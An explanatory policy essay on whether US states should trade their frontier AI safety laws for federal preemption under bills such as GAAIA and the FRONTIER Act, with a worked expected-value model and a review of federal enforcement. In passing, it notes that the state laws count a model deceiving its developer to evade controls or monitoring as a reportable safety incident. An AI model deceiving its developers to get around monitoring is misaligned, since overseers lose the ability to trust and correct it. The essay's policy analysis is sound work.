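# Would a federal AI law be enforced? Distrust of Washington as a reason not to trade away state AI authority

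## What would the states give up, and what would they get in return?

In the United States, the laws that bind developers of advanced AI most directly come from the states. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general statute on AI safety, while California, New York and Illinois each had one for the companies that train the most capable models. Many technology firms and members of Congress don't want fifty legislatures writing fifty sets of rules. Many AI safety advocates want binding duties on the largest companies, which a national law could supply. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress and policy writers tried to satisfy both groups with a trade in which states would lose power to regulate advanced AI and the federal government would adopt a safety transparency law for its largest developers. The trade went through several versions, and the terms on both sides changed each time.

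### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that contradicts it. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Congress can also set a ceiling, which states may not exceed even if their own voters want stricter protection.

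Suppose a state requires AI developers to report any serious safety incident to its emergency office within two days. Congress then passes a law that gives developers fifteen days to report the same incident to a federal agency. If the federal law is a floor, the two-day rule stands, and a developer that waits a week complies with federal law but breaks state law. If the federal law is a ceiling, the developer owes only the fifteen-day report. The state cannot fine it for waiting a week, and the legislature cannot restore the two-day rule, even after a delay causes harm.

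Lawyers also distinguish express preemption from conflict preemption. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The fifteen-day law might, for example, bar states from enforcing rules on AI incident reporting. The two-day rule would then be unenforceable as soon as that provision took effect, and a court would have little to decide beyond whether the provision covers the rule. Conflict preemption can apply without such a provision. A judge compares the two laws and sets the state's aside if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The two-day rule would probably pass the first test, because a developer that reports on the second day meets both deadlines. The developer's better argument would be that Congress deliberately chose fifteen days to leave time for a proper investigation, and that hasty reports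 defeat that purpose. A court would have to decide whether that argument succeeds.

The main proposals for a trade all used express preemption, so much of the argument over them has been about the wording of a single clause, particularly which state laws it would preempt and for how long.

### What the state laws require

A frontier transparency law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the authorities. The plans must state how the company tests its models and how much danger it considers too much, but the law leaves those decisions, and the choice of safeguards, to the company.

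*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the design shared by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs cross. They place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, defined by revenue. They address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to many deaths or serious injuries, or to enormous property damage, in a single incident.

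A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains when it would consider a model a catastrophic risk and how it would respond. The framework must also explain how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and how it decides on release and internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the company's assessment of its risks. The company must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

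Beyond that core the laws diverge:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; duties begin in January 2027 | Enacted by July 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
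| Notable additions | Notice of whistleblower rights and an anonymous internal channel | Ownership and business filings with a state agency | Independent audits, ownership filings, whistleblower notice and channel |

In June 2026 the Illinois bill had passed but still awaited the governor's signature. By late July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill listed it as a state statute, along with the California and New York laws.

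The table also shows states building on one another's laws. California set a fifteen-day deadline in September 2025. Within months, New York set a three-day deadline and a higher top fine. Illinois kept both changes and added outside audits. A state that accepts a federal ceiling on these subjects gives up its current law and the power to build on what other states have passed.

### The offers, 2025 to 2026

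- May to July 2025: the moratorium. A clause in the federal budget package would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI. Negotiators shortened the term to five years before the Senate struck the clause out. States would have received no federal safety law in return.
- Autumn 2025: Dean Ball's proposal. States would enact no laws of four named kinds for three years, and developers would owe two permanent federal transparency duties.
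- 4 June 2026: the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a House discussion draft. States would lose their laws on AI model development for three years, and Congress would adopt a federal version of the state frontier laws.
- 23 July 2026: the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The preemption clause narrowed to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill itself regulates.
- 19 November 2026: revisions to the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to the release that Targeted News Service carried.

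Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump administration, set out his version of the trade in *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. States would give up laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosure and mental health, but only where those laws targeted AI developers. A state could still tell therapists how to use AI, or forbid its schools to buy a given system. General consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws would still apply to AI, as would the common law, the judge-made law under which people sue for harm.

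Federal law would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Companies whose language models have many monthly users would have to publish a model specification, which states how the developer intends the model to behave, with an annex on any changes for children. Ball set separate thresholds because the two groups only partly overlap. Safe Superintelligence Inc. spends large sums on research and plans no public product before it reaches "superintelligence", while Character.AI has a popular companion chatbot and probably a much smaller research budget. The bar on state laws would lapse after three years, but the disclosure requirements would remain.

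He defended the bargain as a way to wait, since nobody yet agrees on what good AI rules look like. He argued that a mass of early state laws would distract developers and eventually limit the technology, and that courts applying the common law could deal with actual harms in the meantime. He conceded that preemption generally works best where there is already a consensus on the right rules, which AI lacks. He also noted that most frontier developers already write the safety documents he wanted to require, which he took as a sign that the burden was light. But if companies already produce these documents by choice, a good part of what the public gains is a guarantee that they will not stop, and that guarantee is worth little unless somebody enforces it.

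Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took up the idea in the House. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemption bill, the Institute for Law & AI reports. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support one. Their draft would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said that the three frontier laws would be "federalized". It also listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The draft itself did not distinguish between "federalizing" a law and preempting it.

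It was hard to say how much further the clause reached, because many state laws do not separate the development of a model from its use. The Future of Privacy Forum gave the example of chatbot laws. A law that governs how a company offers its chatbot to the public would probably survive, but one that forces changes in how the company trains or tests the underlying model might not.

In exchange, GAAIA offered federal duties much like those in the states, protection for whistleblowers, and licensed outside auditors to check the largest developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill also authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads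 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected, telling Roll Call that the bill turned the floor set by the states into "a federal ceiling".

Seven weeks later the sponsors proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws protecting minors, rules for businesses and people who use AI, state procurement rules and laws of general application. Capitol Releases reports that the rewritten bill won the endorsement of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected that GAAIA would shut states out of even light rules on AI transparency. Judging by the sponsors' summary, California's training-data law now seems safe, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The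 three frontier laws would not be safe, because the sponsors name them as targets of the preemption clause.

The federal side of the bargain changed as well. The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which goes well beyond publishing plans and reporting incidents. GAAIA's whistleblower section was dropped. The sponsors presented the result as a single national standard in place of a patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

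Other offers were circulating by the end of the year. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Three other House members released a rival outline the day Trahan published her revisions, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

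### Two doubts about the federal side

The state laws and the House bills are similar in wording. GAAIA would have given developers fifteen days to report an incident, the same as California, while New York and Illinois allow three. Unlike the state laws, GAAIA left models that deceive their developers out of its definition of a critical safety incident, but the FRONTIER Act put them back. GAAIA's auditing regime was more elaborate than the one in Illinois, and California and New York have nothing like it. A reader who cared only about the wording could reasonably prefer either the state laws or the bills, and could ask the sponsors to fix whatever they disliked in the bills.

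Many AI safety advocates, though, were concerned less with the bill's wording than with follow-through, meaning what must happen after a law is signed for it to work: funding, rules, enforcement and later strengthening. A crux is a belief whose reversal would change a person's conclusion. If an advocate's crux is that fifteen days is too long, an amendment shortening the deadline to 72 hours would win her support. But a shorter deadline would not win over someone whose crux is that Washington will ignore the law.

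This distrust comes down to two doubts. The first is that the federal government would not enforce the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license the auditors and receive the incident reports. Federal or state attorneys general would have to go to court for penalties. The preemption clause requires much less. Once it is in effect, a company can invoke it against a state that tries to enforce its own law, whether or not the Under Secretary has hired anyone.

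The other doubt is whether Congress would strengthen the law later. Transparency duties are a modest beginning. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step" and said that more action was needed. Carson complained in June that Congress had stalled on technology for two decades while state legislatures acted. If Congress passed the law and then stalled, a ceiling would hold the states to that first step for as long as the preemption lasted.

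## How does distrust of Washington become a reason to refuse the trade?

Expecting a law to fail is not yet a reason to oppose it. Someone who thought that federal officials would ignore a frontier transparency law could let Congress pass it anyway, since an ignored law does little harm. The trade is different because it has a price, and the states pay that price whether or not the federal law works. Written out, the argument for refusing goes like this:

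1. A preemption clause does its work as soon as it takes effect. Federal duties on AI developers do much less until Congress funds an agency, officials write rules, and someone takes offenders to court.
2. A signed law can still fail. Officials may not enforce it, Congress may not update it, or a later administration may dismantle it.
3. States that have given up their authority cannot make up for the failure.
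4. The trade therefore leaves the public worse off unless the federal law is very likely to work, or is so much better than the state laws that it justifies a gamble.

The opening claim is close to a fact about how statutes work. The rest depends on forecasts and on the terms of the bill, and people who have the same worries about AI disagree about both.

### The states pay first

A company can invoke a preemption clause in court without help from any federal official, and doing so could shield it even from state laws the clause does not cover. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and technology critics predicted that companies would claim that nearly any state AI law regulated "development", which GAAIA would have barred states from regulating. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a good case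 to avoid years of litigation. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," the coalition wrote. Tighter wording would weaken this effect by making such claims harder to argue.

GAAIA authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had an appropriation of $15 million, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in separate appropriations bills. If it had not, the states would still have lost their laws. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), Trahan told Justin Hendrix that CAISI did not have the resources to do the job, and that she and Obernolte would "have to get the appropriations to match". J.B. Branch, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the bill was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

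Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. One side delivers now in return for a promise that nobody can make the other side keep. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that such problems can block bargains that would benefit everyone, because no outside authority can enforce the promises of people in power. Congress has this problem because one Congress cannot oblige the next to fund an agency or pass a stronger law. The problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, since Trahan could fight hard for CAISI's funding and still lose the vote.

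The usual remedy is to change who acts first, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked for roughly that in 2025. She had co-sponsored an amendment to the moratorium and then turned against it. The Center for American Progress (2025) quotes her as saying that Congress could not block the states until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Her condition addresses the risk that Congress never passes a federal statute, but not the risk that it passes one that goes unenforced. Addressing that second risk would require delaying preemption until the enforcing agency was operating.

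### Neglect, drift and dismantling

GAAIA was more vulnerable to neglect than its similarity to the state laws suggests, because most of its improvements on those laws depended on officials being willing to act. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under GAAIA, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents.

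Auditing is similar. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors under vague standards, and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. GAAIA directed CAISI to write rules on licensing and conflicts of interest that might have prevented this. But if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules, the federal law would lose most of its advantage over the state laws. Bullock concedes that the bill's value depends on the assumption that CAISI and the department "will do a decent job", and adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

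Jonathan Nash's *Null Preemption* (2010) uses that term for cases in which the federal government stops states from regulating a subject and does not regulate it either. The 2025 moratorium would have been null preemption by design, because it came with no federal replacement (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An unenforced frontier law would have much the same effect. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium", and that she would not sign on to one. Her critics doubt that the standard in her bill would stay meaningful once other people had to carry it out.

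A law that goes unenforced is harder to spot in advance than one that is empty by design, but it is easier to fix. Senators could see from the text of the moratorium that it offered nothing, and they struck it out by 99 votes to 1. Nobody can tell from a bill's text whether it will be neglected. But a new administration can start enforcing a neglected statute without asking Congress for anything, whereas an empty one gives it nothing to enforce.

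A law can also fail even when officials enforce it faithfully. In a 2004 article on American social policy, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described what he called policy drift, in which a policy's effects change without any vote because the rules stay the same while the world around them changes. The federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still $7.25 sixteen years later, although prices had risen by about half. Opponents of a higher minimum could cut its real value just by preventing a vote.

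A frontier law could drift much faster. If it identifies dangerous models by the computing power used in training, it will miss more of them as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. GAAIA's drafters anticipated this. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could have updated key definitions by rule. That would have helped if the Secretary used the power, but only Congress could have turned a disclosure law into one that required particular safeguards.

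The Institute for Law & AI judged in an autumn 2025 post that a polarised climate had made it harder than ever for Congress to pass legislation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Bullock saw this slowness as a risk of the trade, because state AI laws have proved so much easier to pass than federal ones that GAAIA might have locked in a framework from 2026 "indefinitely", however far the technology moved on.

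The remaining worry is dismantling. In the 2025 letter *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, a group of state legislators writing with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, observed that federal AI policy consisted of executive orders that "come and go with the tides". This is a weaker point against the trade than it looks, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. A president can still leave posts empty, move staff elsewhere and propose a smaller budget, and dismantling then becomes hard to tell from neglect.

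Roll Call reported that CAISI's authorities under GAAIA would terminate three years after enactment, about when the preemption clause was due to lapse. If Congress had done nothing at that point, the states could have legislated again, but the federal body in charge of the audits would have lost its powers.

### What the states could still do

The argument fails if states can enforce the federal law themselves. Under GAAIA, state attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal Attorney General and could have opted in to receive the companies' non-public reports. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office anticipated the distrust and said states would have these powers "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

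If the federal government did not enforce the law, California or New York could have sued, which is a serious reply to the fear of non-enforcement. But the Washington Examiner reported that the federal government could have frozen and overridden a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could in principle have taken over the case and then settled it cheaply.

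Even without that power, shared enforcement would do nothing about drift. A state attorney general can enforce only the federal rules that exist. She cannot write quality standards Commerce never issued, shorten a deadline that proved too long, or add safeguards Congress did not require.

### Who held this doubt?

The argument began as doubt about whether Congress would pass any AI law at all. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) had argued that rules for AI models belong at the national level. They questioned whether California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, could hire people able to oversee the technology. They also thought one state's tolerance for risk should not decide the matter for the whole country.

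Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, answered critics of state AI bills in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). He was writing in June 2025, when the Senate was considering the moratorium and New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature. Salib granted most of the critics' complaints but said they would apply to any law, since every statute has vague terms and every regulator is short of money. He argued that rejecting a decent state law in favour of a federal one made sense only for someone who could describe a better law and had reason to expect it from Congress. He saw no such reason, because the Trump administration was "explicitly and stridently opposed" to AI safety regulation and had rescinded even President Biden's mild executive order on AI. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, and Salib considered even four years "an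 eternity in the world of AI".

Salib never claimed that officials would ignore a federal safety law once it was enacted, and he allowed that the RAISE Act might be better as a federal statute with a well-funded agency behind it. His case against the moratorium therefore does not apply to GAAIA, and anyone who wanted to refuse GAAIA needed another reason. GAAIA put preemption and federal duties in the same bill, so the states would keep their authority if Congress did not pass it.

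His point about regulators and money also counts against the later argument. The critic has to show that federal enforcement would be worse than state enforcement. Showing that CAISI might be short of staff is not enough, because a state attorney general's office might be too.

Ball and Rozenshtein had also suggested that Congress might be choosing not to regulate AI models rather than failing to. They cited a 2024 Senate roadmap that gave catastrophic risk a low priority, and noted that neither main presidential candidate was campaigning for such rules. If they were right, it is unfair to call Congress broken, but a deliberate refusal is at least as strong a reason as gridlock to doubt that Congress would strengthen a weak law.

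Public Citizen's reaction to GAAIA showed the plainest distrust of federal follow-through. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), Branch mocked the idea that Congress would "somehow get its act together" and said the bill did not guarantee serious safeguards from Congress or federal agencies. Together with his remark about federal workers, this shows that he doubted both that the law would be enforced and that Congress would later strengthen it. He overstated the case, since GAAIA did place binding duties on the largest developers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also had many other complaints about the bill, including its lack of provisions on housing discrimination and AI companions. During the 2025 moratorium fight, its *Stop AI Preemption* had already told supporters that Congress always promises to act on technology eventually.

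For people who write mainly about catastrophic risk, doubt about Washington is usually one consideration among several. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews a four-page White House outline from March 2026 that asked Congress to build up technical expertise in the national security agencies. Mowshowitz had "zero expectation" that the agencies would use that expertise to tackle the important frontier risks, but he could imagine accepting preemption if the bill left state laws on those risks in place and was well written and well implemented. Bullock worried about Lutnick and lock-in but still wanted Congress to pass a narrower version of the bill.

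Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a December letter to congressional leaders, came closer to refusing outright. Its signatories, who included whistleblower groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, opposed any deal that exchanged federal whistleblower protection for preemption. They noted that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law despite years of debate. But their main reason, which would hold even if federal officials were diligent, was that a right to report violations is little use after Congress has wiped out the laws a company might violate.

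Most of the organised opposition to GAAIA was about the bill's terms rather than distrust of Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, wrote in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just for being too modest. It objected that the bill required no actual safety measures while endangering state laws on hiring, children's safety and artists' likenesses. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

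Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes a letter against the bill signed by more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states. The lawmakers called the preemption provision "extremely broad" and expected the industry to use it against laws that the sponsors had not meant to affect. These objections would apply even if the GAAIA were perfectly enforced.

Some of the distrust was directed at the industry-backed campaign for preemption rather than at Washington. In late 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht reported in *The Night Before Preemption* that opponents suspected the campaign's new talk of a federal framework was a political trick. They doubted that the other side would ever make a real offer, and a published bill with real duties in it largely answers that doubt.

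Bullock made the most direct estimate of what decided people's positions on GAAIA. He thought that if the bill clearly preempted only the three frontier laws and others like them, "an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would probably support it or stay neutral. If he is right, the breadth of preemption decided the question for most of them, and distrust of Washington did so for few. Consistent with his view, Public Knowledge objected to GAAIA and then endorsed the narrower FRONTIER Act. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, was openly enthusiastic about GAAIA, calling it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date.

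Still, Bullock's estimate is one insider's judgment, and public letters may leave out their signers' private reasons. A coalition of a hundred groups will lead with the complaint they all share, and people who lobby Congress have little to gain from telling its members that they aren't trusted. The record shows that informed advocates took the doubt seriously, but not that it was what stopped most of them from accepting a deal.

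### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much trust the trade requires. Let F be the worth of the federal law as written, and G the worth of later improvements to it, which Congress makes with probability q. Let S be the worth of the existing state laws, and H the worth of later state laws, which arrive with probability r. Federal officials enforce their law with probability p, and states enforce theirs with probability s. Someone who cares only about frontier safety should accept a federal ceiling if

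p(F + qG) > s(S + rH)

The chance of enforcement multiplies everything on its side, because strengthening a law that officials ignore achieves nothing.

In an example with invented values, the federal law is much better on paper (F = 10 against S = 4). Later improvements would be worth G = 10 at the federal level and H = 12 in the states. The states have an even chance of making their improvements (r = 0.5) and always enforce what they pass (s = 1). Refusing the trade is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10.

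If the chance that Congress strengthens its law is 0.3, accepting is worth p × (10 + 3), or 13p, and the trade breaks even when p is 10/13, about 0.77. If that chance is only 0.1, accepting is worth 11p and the break-even point rises to 0.91. A person who thinks federal enforcement has a 0.5 chance should refuse in both cases, even though the federal law is worth two and a half times as much as the state laws when it passes.

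The result depends on the assumption that states always enforce their laws. The table gives the lowest chance of federal enforcement at which the trade breaks even.

| Chance that Congress strengthens the law (q) | States always enforce (s = 1) | s = 0.8 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

An advocate who distrusts the states nearly as much as Washington falls on the right side of the table, where a moderately reliable federal government is enough to make the trade worthwhile.

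The laws that states have not yet written matter even more, supplying 6 of the 10 points on the states' side. Without them, refusing is worth only 4 points, and with q = 0.3 the trade breaks even at a federal enforcement chance of about 0.31. Someone who thinks the states have largely finished legislating on frontier AI should therefore take the deal even if she sees a two-in-three chance that Washington will fail to enforce the law. Bullock likewise considered the loss of state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 "by far the more important issue" with GAAIA's broad preemption, ahead of the loss of existing laws.

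### Why a floor nearly removes the problem

Under a federal floor, the public keeps the 10 points of state protection if federal enforcement fails. If enforcement succeeds, the public has at least the better of the two regimes, worth 13 points when q = 0.3. If p is the probability of federal enforcement, the floor's expected worth is 13p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 3p, which is more than the 10 points from refusal for any p above zero. When p is 0.5, a floor is worth 11.5 points, refusal 10, and a ceiling 6.5.

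Congress let the federal minimum wage fall behind inflation, which hurt workers in states that relied on it, but around thirty states set higher minimums on their own.

A federal floor could still weaken state protection. State legislators might decide that Washington had dealt with AI and turn to other subjects. If this cut the chance of later state laws from 0.5 to 0.3, state protection would be worth 7.6 instead of 10, and the floor would be better than refusal only if the chance of federal enforcement exceeded 0.44. The floor would also still preempt state laws that conflicted with it.

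The Demand Progress coalition and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, both asked for a strong federal floor. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg wanted Congress to handle existential safety and national security and let states go further where they saw fit. But a floor gives almost nothing to Obernolte and the companies that backed preemption. They wanted a single national rule, and fifty legislatures building on a federal minimum would not provide one. A floor removes the need to trust Washington mainly because states would no longer be trading away their authority.

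### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model counts only frontier safety laws. If preemption also overrides state laws on children's chatbots or hiring, the value of those laws should be added to the value of refusing the trade. Adding just 3 points for them raises the value of refusing to 13. With q = 0.3, the trade then cannot be worth more than refusing, even if federal enforcement is certain. People with no particular distrust of Washington could therefore reject GAAIA, and a narrower preemption clause reduces how much trust a bill needs.

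The argument also leaves out how long preemption would last. GAAIA's preemption has a three-year term, which limits what the states stood to lose, though three years is a long time if Salib is right about the pace of AI. Enforcement also comes in degrees, and some companies will obey a law because their lawyers, investors or customers expect it, even if nobody enforces it.

The probabilities can also change together. A frightening incident could make officials more willing to enforce the law and Congress more willing to strengthen it at the same time. Bullock thinks a federal statute is worth having partly for that reason, since it would give the executive branch powers and expertise to use when there was the political will to act.

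Finally, the right-hand side of the formula assumes that refusing the trade preserves the states' position. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argued that it might not, because safety advocates would lose influence as AI became a mainstream political issue. He thought they should compare the current deal with the worse one that might come later.

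## What does the Trump administration's record say about enforcement?

Whether the trade is worth making depends heavily on p, the chance that federal officials enforce the law Congress gives them. Those officials answer to President Trump until January 2029. If a bill with GAAIA's three-year preemption term passed early in 2027, his appointees would administer it for about two of the three years. Most of the case for a low p comes from Trump's first year back in office. In his second year, his administration took an AI company's best models off the market, which few people would have predicted from the first year's documents.

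### Repeal, and a speech in Paris

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, told companies training the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that the state frontier laws later adopted. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken" under it and to write an action plan for AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces the text of these instructions.

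The reporting duty Biden imposed resembled what a frontier transparency law would require, so its repeal is fairly direct evidence of what this White House thought of such duties in 2025. A Democratic administration might not have followed through either. Biden's Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when he left office.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He acknowledged that some safety concerns were still real but wanted governments to hold back. The speech was aimed largely at Europeans, so it is weak evidence of how an American agency would treat an American statute. But Vance was still making the same case in September 2026, when he praised the administration's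 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In July 2025, the White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The 28-page plan says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", a line Construction Dive quoted, and asks agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) saw in it a deepening split with the Biden administration's focus on safety.

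The passage most relevant to enforcement concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It called for a review of every investigation the commission had opened under Biden, to ensure that none would "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the commission's finished cases, with the aim of modifying or setting aside any that imposed the same burden.

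In December 2025 the commission, citing the Action Plan, set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to generate fake product reviews. Rytr is a small company, and the case had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Still, officials who dislike a law can usually just neglect it, and here they went back and undid a case the government had already won. The commission had not given up on AI enforcement altogether. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

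America's AI Action Plan says federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not define "prudent".

The plan has substantial safety provisions, which its critics often don't mention. It acknowledges that researchers understand the inner workings of frontier systems poorly. It proposes that the Pentagon's research agency lead a programme on interpretability (the study of why a model produces a given output), methods for controlling models, and ways to make them harder to manipulate. It also calls for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and for agencies to prepare for AI incidents much as they already prepare for cyberattacks.

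None of this required AI companies to do anything. CAISI was to test models in partnership with their developers, so a developer could decline. The drafters proposed binding requirements mainly for biosecurity. Laboratories that take federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, and the government would create ways to enforce this rather than rely on "voluntary attestation". The administration's planners therefore understood why a voluntary promise can fail, but they did not apply that lesson to frontier AI developers.

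### The campaign against state AI laws

In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December, Trump turned to the states. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until Congress passed one, gave several agencies work to do:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
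- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to pick out some for the task force.
- States on that list would lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempted conflicting state laws.
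- The FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

Commerce's list had to include any law that might compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violated the First Amendment. Frontier transparency laws consist mostly of disclosure requirements. The order did not name California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, and a disclosure law that respects the Constitution would not fit the description. But if a developer challenged a federal frontier law on free-speech grounds, the Justice Department would have to defend it against arguments similar to those the White House had encouraged the department to make against the states. On the other hand, the instruction to the Federal Communications Commission suggests that the White House could accept disclosure requirements if they were federal.

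The Justice Department's two best-known cases under this policy helped xAI. xAI had sued Colorado over a law, due to take effect in June 2026, that required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-driven decisions that disfavour people because of traits such as race or sex. The department joined the case on 24 April 2026. This was the first time the federal government had joined litigation against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

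Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature soon replaced the law with a lighter one. It is hard to say how much the federal government contributed to that change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once and many of them wanted to soften it. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Colorado statute, even though the state had already repealed it, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

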